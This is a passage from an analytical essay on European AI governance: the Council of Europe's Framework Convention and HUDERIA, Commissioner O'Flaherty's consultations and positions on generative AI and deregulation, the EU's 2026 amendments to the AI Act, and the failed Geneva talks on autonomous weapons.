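The rules on remedies come closest to what Mijatović wanted. People must receive enough information to challenge a decision and must be able to complain to a competent authority, and they should normally know when they are dealing with a machine. These duties apply only if the system significantly affects human rights, and the right to information for contesting a decision applies only if the system "substantially informed" it. States decide what those words mean. If the city claimed that the score was only one of many things its officials considered, the woman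 it flagged might have no right to that information. The treaty does not reverse the burden of proof, and it leaves complaints by public interest organisations to national law.

The treaty's wording probably had to be looser for states with so many different legal systems to agree on it. The looser wording also lets a state join without changing much.

### HUDERIA and the wait for ratifications

HUDERIA, an assessment method that the treaty's drafting committee adopted in November 2024, supplies some of the procedure missing from Article 16. Users first examine the system's purpose, design and setting to decide whether it needs closer assessment. They then consult the people it may affect and estimate how serious, widespread, likely and reversible the harm could be. They plan how to prevent or repair that harm, and repeat the process as the system or its surroundings change. The method is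 close to the first of the ten steps, but no state has to use it, even if it ratifies the treaty.

The treaty is not yet in force. By late October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed it, but only the EU had ratified it, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* on Overheid.nl, the Dutch government's treaty database. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026. The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

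The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU's ratification counts toward the five, but the EU is not a member state, so four more are needed, including at least three from member states. A three-month waiting period follows the fifth ratification, so even if all four came in December 2026, the treaty would not enter into force before April 2027. Fifteen of the 46 member states have signed, which is all 19 members outside the EU except Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye. No EU country has signed separately, though the EU's ratification extends to its territory.

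### How much of this came from Mijatović

The Explanatory Report never mentions the Commissioner. Its list of texts that negotiators took into account includes work by the OECD, UNESCO, the G7, the EU, the Committee of Ministers and the Parliamentary Assembly, but not the 2019 Recommendation.

Even so, one paragraph of the report is almost certainly related to the Follow-up. Both texts list the areas where AI may cause harm, in the same order: welfare benefits, credit, recruitment and staff retention, criminal justice, immigration and border control, policing, and targeted advertising. The wording is often identical, as in "the creditworthiness of potential clients". Both then warn of damage to social justice, to trust between citizens and government, and to elections or the democratic process. The treaty's drafters added asylum and changed a few phrases.

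The match is too close to be a coincidence. The Follow-up came out on 9 May 2023, according to IOI's *The Commissioner for Human Rights publishes report “Human rights by design”* (2023). The Committee of Ministers' secretariat sent the Parliamentary Assembly a draft of the Explanatory Report in March 2024, according to a letter the Assembly published (PACE, 2024). The drafters probably took the passage from Mijatović, although both texts may draw on an older document. The shared passage explains why AI needs rules but does not impose any. Where the treaty does impose rules, they are usually weaker than she wanted.

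Campaigners such as Access Now cited the Commissioner openly, which shows that they found her arguments useful, but not that governments accepted them. The treaty negotiators' list includes the Committee of Ministers' 2020 recommendation, whose rule on suspending risky systems resembles hers. If the Committee's experts took ideas from her, some may have reached the negotiators indirectly.

Most of the national measures have a more obvious cause than the recommendations. The Dutch House called for an algorithm register in the same month that the government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. Spain set up its agency with the coming AI Act in mind. The campaigners who defeated SyRI sued in 2018, before the ten steps existed. Another of Mijatović's examples is a Finnish case from 2017, the year before she took office, in which a tribunal penalised a bank for discriminatory automated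 lending decisions.

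## O'Flaherty on generative AI, deregulation and weapons

O'Flaherty took two positions on AI in 2024, his first year in office, and has kept both. One is that a human must stay at the centre of judicial decisions. A judge might use software to search case law, for example, but would still have to reach the judgment and answer for it. The other is that existing human rights law applies to AI, so governments have duties whether or not they pass a law specific to AI. A Dutch court relied on the same principle in its 2020 SyRI judgment.

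Generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, tests the second position. The 2019 Recommendation was written with scoring and sorting systems in mind, before ChatGPT existed. O'Flaherty held two consultations in Paris in 2025 to find out how generative AI affects people's rights and whether European rules cover it.

### What the experts told him in May 2025

Twelve experts joined the first consultation, on 27 and 28 May 2025. Half worked at universities. Others came from Microsoft, the World Economic Forum, the Holy See and the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, which O'Flaherty used to run. His office summarised the discussion in the Council of Europe's *The Human Line* (2025), which does not attribute opinions to individuals and has no disclaimer separating the group's views from his. Because it summarises a meeting he chaired and is not a policy statement, it is safest to attribute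 to him only the views he has since repeated.

The most original finding concerned "careless speech", meaning answers that are subtly wrong, incomplete or slanted but sound clear and confident. A chatbot might explain a tenant's rights correctly but leave out the one exception that applies to the person asking, who would probably not notice without legal knowledge. The experts feared that such errors, repeated on a large scale, would narrow the range of ideas and opinions people encounter.

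The experts also worried that language models can combine what people post, knowingly or not, into detailed profiles that predict what someone will buy, watch or react to. They called these profiles "data cages".

They also worried about companion chatbots. Citing the *Harvard Business Review*, they noted that companionship and therapy had become the leading use of generative AI in 2025. They accepted that these products might relieve loneliness, but thought that long-term use could isolate people further, with children, the elderly and the bereaved most at risk. This long-term effect is a forecast, since few people had used such products for long.

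The experts worried most that nobody would supervise agentic AI (systems that act on their own to reach a goal), especially in military and security work. They wanted people always to have the right to challenge a machine's decision. They also observed that governments widely use AI to catch benefit fraud but rarely use it to find people who are missing out on benefits.

Their conclusions on regulation are harder to reconcile. They judged Europe's existing rules sufficient for emerging AI, even for artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for AI with human-like abilities. They thought the real difficulty was getting companies to understand and apply the rules. But they also asked for a new liability framework for harm caused by general-purpose AI, and for rules on how providers should disclose sources and present conflicting views. Existing rules are of little help to someone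 who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice if they don't settle who pays for the harm.

The experts also dismissed fears of extinction as a distraction from present problems. Yet in the same discussion they listed loss of human control, widespread AI-enabled hacking and concentration of power as the most notable risks of artificial general intelligence. These risks are much of what worries people who fear extinction, so the experts needed to justify the dismissal, but the summary includes no argument for it.

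### What campaigners told him in November 2025

Eight civil society organisations took part in the second consultation, on 6 and 7 November 2025. They included Access Now, the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, the privacy group noyb, the children's rights group 5Rights, and StopFake, which tracks Russian disinformation. The Council of Europe's summary, *Governing Generative AI* (2026), states that the views in it are those of the participants and not necessarily the Commissioner's. However, the press release of 17 March 2026 presented warnings from the summary as O'Flaherty's.

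The campaigners described harms that were already happening. Websites posing as newspapers had multiplied during Russia's war against Ukraine, making it harder for readers to tell fact from fiction. Language models were producing false statements about real people, who might never find out and so could not ask for a correction. Someone who objects to the use of their data may also be too late if a company has already trained a model on it. The groups therefore wanted companies to get consent first, including when an update adds an AI assistant to a product people already use.

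Their best example is Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition service from people's photographs. A non-governmental organisation complained in four countries, and the data protection authorities found that the company had no legal basis for processing the images. Enforcing those decisions is difficult because Clearview has no establishment in the EU. The example supports the May experts in one respect, since existing law covered the case, but it also shows that such law can achieve little when it is hard to enforce.

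The groups opposed an absolute ban on social media for children, which could cut young people off from civic life, and proposed making companies prove that AI products meant for children are safe. They asked for researchers and journalists to have access to data about AI systems, and for governments to ban certain uses of AI, including autonomous weapons that select and attack people.

All eight groups campaign on these subjects, and no company or regulator was present to disagree. Some of the groups' claims needed independent checking. For instance, they said that companies were employing fewer people on safety and human rights, but the summary includes no figures.

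### Seven elements of oversight

O'Flaherty set out a fuller position under his own name on 15 December 2025, at a conference in London organised by the Parliamentary Assembly and the British parliament. *Parliamentary Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (O'Flaherty, 2025) divides effective oversight into seven elements and grades progress on most of them.

| Element | What he asked for | His grade |
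|---|---|---|
| Scope | A wide definition of AI, and rules for public bodies, companies, security services and armed forces | Definition "more or less achieved"; public and private sectors "not so good"; security and military "bad" |
| Breadth of risk | Attention to every kind of harm, with human rights treaties as the guide | Patchy |
| Lifecycle testing | Checks on human rights compliance throughout a system's life | States and industry find it very difficult |
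| Strong regulators | Strong mandates, enough money and the right expertise | Very uneven across Europe |
| Remedies | People who know they can seek a remedy and can actually get one | Patchy |
| Human control | Humans in charge in all circumstances | None given |
| Algorithmic transparency | Enough access to algorithms to oversee and control them | None given, but he blamed industry for resisting |

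These are one experienced official's impressions. O'Flaherty did not explain his criteria or say which states had done badly. The list is also less exact than the ten steps, because it gives no rule for when an authority must stop using a system. Its advantage is that it covers what a country needs before anyone can supervise AI, whereas Mijatović had concentrated on what a public body should do with a particular system.

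He recommended the HUDERIA method for lifecycle testing. To address the shortage of expertise, he proposed giving national human rights institutions a formal place in AI oversight, which he called an easy solution. He praised Ireland, the Netherlands and Denmark as the only three member states to have done so. This may be harder than he suggested. The campaigners had told him a month earlier that governments were giving human rights bodies new oversight duties without more money, and even institutions that can recognise discrimination need engineers to test a model for it.

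O'Flaherty's remarks on human control are better than the usual demand for a "human in the loop". He wanted overseers who are "smart, empowered, and enabled" and who do not come to see the machine as a friend. The May experts had described soldiers supervising AI systems that they trusted more than their own judgement. The same can happen in an office, as with the officials in the invented city who merely confirm the fraud scores.

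On transparency, he rejected the industry's description of AI as a "magic box" and insisted that outsiders can get enough access to exercise control. He is probably right that they can audit a system as a whole, but he is too confident if he also meant that they can explain a large language model's individual answers.

O'Flaherty also urged the parliamentarians to get the Framework Convention ratified, saying that it "comes to nothing" until then. The United Kingdom, his host, had signed the convention but not ratified it.

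### His case against deregulation

In the last part of the London speech, O'Flaherty attacked the idea that AI needs little or no regulation. He first argued that states have a legal duty to protect people, so they may not simply leave AI companies alone. This is his strongest argument, but it only sets a minimum. It would rule out abolishing remedies for discrimination, but it does not settle whether a company with 40 employees must keep a particular set of records.

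He then turned to trust, citing research that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had published on 4 December 2025. The research found that the British public wants safe and well-regulated AI. This is a good democratic reason to regulate, but weaker evidence that regulation makes people trust AI. Showing that would require comparing people's attitudes before and after a law or between countries.

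He also asked his audience to imagine Henry Ford telling Parliament in 1900 that the roads needed no rules because each car would regulate itself. The comparison works against anyone who wants no rules at all, but the history helps him less because some of Britain's early road rules were bad. An 1865 law held motor vehicles to 4 miles per hour and required someone to walk in front. In 1896 Parliament freed light vehicles from those restrictions and set a higher speed limit, and few people now think that was a mistake.

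O'Flaherty countered the claim that regulation stifles innovation by pointing to China, whose AI industry he called the most regulated in the world and one of the most creative. The same argument had come up at his May consultation, with the Chinese company DeepSeek and its language model as the example. China disproves the claim that heavy regulation always prevents innovation, but it does not show how European rules affect innovation, because China also differs in its market, its public funding and the aims of its rules. The experts at the May consultation added that the Chinese standards took too little account of human rights.

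O'Flaherty's best evidence on Europe came from an article by Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University. By his summary, Europe lags behind the United States because of shallow and fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, a risk-averse culture, immigration policies that keep out skilled workers, and the lack of a single digital market in the EU. He concluded that the lag has nothing to do with regulation. That goes too far, because bankruptcy and immigration rules are regulation, and AI regulation could still be a smaller cause. But the list supports the view that weakening the AI Act would leave most of Europe's problem in place, which is enough to put the burden of proof on those who want to weaken it.

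### The argument for simpler EU rules

The European Commission had proposed changes to the AI Act in November 2025, in a package known as the Digital Omnibus. Its defenders did not ask for self-regulation, and their best argument was about timing. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards for compliance were late, as were the national authorities and testing arrangements. Companies could have faced penalties for failing to meet standards that were still unfinished. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the law that resulted, these delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

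They also wanted to remove duplication, because a manufacturer of medical devices or lifts that contain AI might have to prove much the same thing under both the AI Act and older product safety law. They argued that companies should not lose all the concessions for small firms as soon as they stop being small. In the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, Marilena Raouna, Cyprus's deputy minister for European affairs, said that legal certainty and uniform application across the EU would help innovation; Bradford's list also included fragmentation.

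Both of O'Flaherty's consultations partly support this. The May experts said companies needed clearer guidance, and the campaigners acknowledged that the AI Act's requirement of human oversight was hard to turn into technical standards. But the campaigners opposed the package, which they thought was vague and likely to weaken protection. They also feared that countries hoping to join the EU, such as those in the Western Balkans, might conclude from it that innovation comes before rights. These countries were already copying EU rules into their own law.

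O'Flaherty's remarks in March 2026 were more cautious than theirs. The Council of Europe quoted him as saying, "Simplification must not mean the removal of safeguards." He warned that the changes, if handled carelessly, could suggest that human rights come second to deregulation. He complained that millions were being spent on lobbying for deregulation while organisations that protect the public were losing their funding. He also called for consistent enforcement of the AI Act, the EU's data protection law and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. In these remarks he did not name any provision of the Omnibus that legislators should reject, so it is hard to say whether they did what he wanted.

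### What the EU adopted

The European Parliament approved the AI part of the package on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Governments approved it on 29 June, and the regulation came into force on 27 July.

The largest change is a delay to the duties for high-risk AI. Those for stand-alone systems, such as software that filters job applicants, now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Those for AI built into products apply from 2 August 2028. The delay also covers the fundamental rights assessments under Article 27, so the invented city could run its fraud software through most of 2027 without one.

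Legislators weakened the duty on AI literacy, but less than the Commission had proposed. The original Act required companies and public bodies to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. The Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on itself and on governments to encourage training, a proposal the campaigners had criticised. The final text keeps a duty on employers, but only to take measures that support their staff's AI literacy. This meets part of the campaigners' objection, but does not show that they or O'Flaherty influenced the outcome.

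The new law tightens EU rules in one area by banning, from December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider can break the ban without intending such use if the result was foreseeable and its safeguards were inadequate. The law firm Steptoe explained in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* that the existing prohibitions stayed in force, as did the duties on makers of general-purpose models, including the models behind chatbots.

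Deregulation is therefore too strong a word for the result as a whole, but O'Flaherty's worry was justified for high-risk systems. People harmed by errors in these systems before December 2027 will not have the new protections, because of delays for which standards bodies and governments were responsible. The dispute also continued over data protection law. In May 2026 the Parliament was still working on a companion proposal to amend it, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

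### Military AI and the Geneva talks

In London, O'Flaherty had given military AI his worst grade, and the Framework Convention does not cover national defence. He discussed military AI on 13 November 2026 in a Shout Out, the Council of Europe's *AI in conflict* (2026). It opens with an imagined "factory of targets" in which algorithms select people for attack and follow them home to their families.

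Ancsy (2026), citing the Hungarian news agency MTI, reported in *Európa Tanács* that O'Flaherty said armed forces already use AI in intelligence, target identification and decisions on the use of force, and that the question now is whether people have meaningful control over it. He accepted that responsible use of such systems could help protect civilians and reduce military casualties. But he said they can be opaque and unpredictable, they may rely on old or biased data, and errors have already had devastating results. He added that technology developed for war can later be used in civilian life to manipulate information or disrupt infrastructure.

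O'Flaherty also said that weapons able to select and attack targets without further human action were already in use. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) described the drones killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza as semi-autonomous, with humans still remotely in control. Both accounts can be true, because O'Flaherty's description also fits weapons very different from a drone that selects and kills a person without human control. For decades, some warships have carried guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles.

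O'Flaherty asked the governments meeting in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to establish in law that humans must keep meaningful control over the use of force and take responsibility for it. These governments belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers, and they were to decide whether to start negotiating rules on autonomous weapons. His request was less specific than the ban on using such weapons against people that the campaigners had proposed to him a year earlier. The UN and the Red Cross had already called for urgent rules in August, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026), and the Red Cross wanted binding ones drafted within a year.

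The governments did not agree to negotiate a binding protocol. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. Russia held up the agenda on the first day, and the United States then proposed five years of discussion about optional guidelines. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026), a commentator who supports a treaty, writes that a clear majority favoured negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Over the last night the majority gave up one phrase after another. The protocol became "an instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. The draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" at about two in the morning, but both had been removed by half past three, after Russia reportedly objected.

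The 128 countries were left with an agreement to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal force is undecided. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* that they will continue talks until 2028. Some negotiators thought the agreement was better than nothing, while the Red Cross regretted it and repeated its call for a treaty.

Under an earlier draft, the instrument would mainly have clarified existing law and added new rules only where necessary. There is a reasonable case for that approach, and O'Flaherty himself started in 2024 from the position that existing law already applies to AI. But the laws of war depend on a commander being able to foresee roughly what a weapon will do. If nobody can, a court will struggle to hold the commander responsible, and a rule requiring human control would fill that gap.

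O'Flaherty had little chance of changing the result. He published his appeal three days before the conference opened, and neither Russia nor the United States is among the 46 states he advises. Løvold concluded that governments serious about binding rules will have to pursue them outside the Geneva forum. Such a treaty could bind European states without Russian or American consent, but it would not bind either country.
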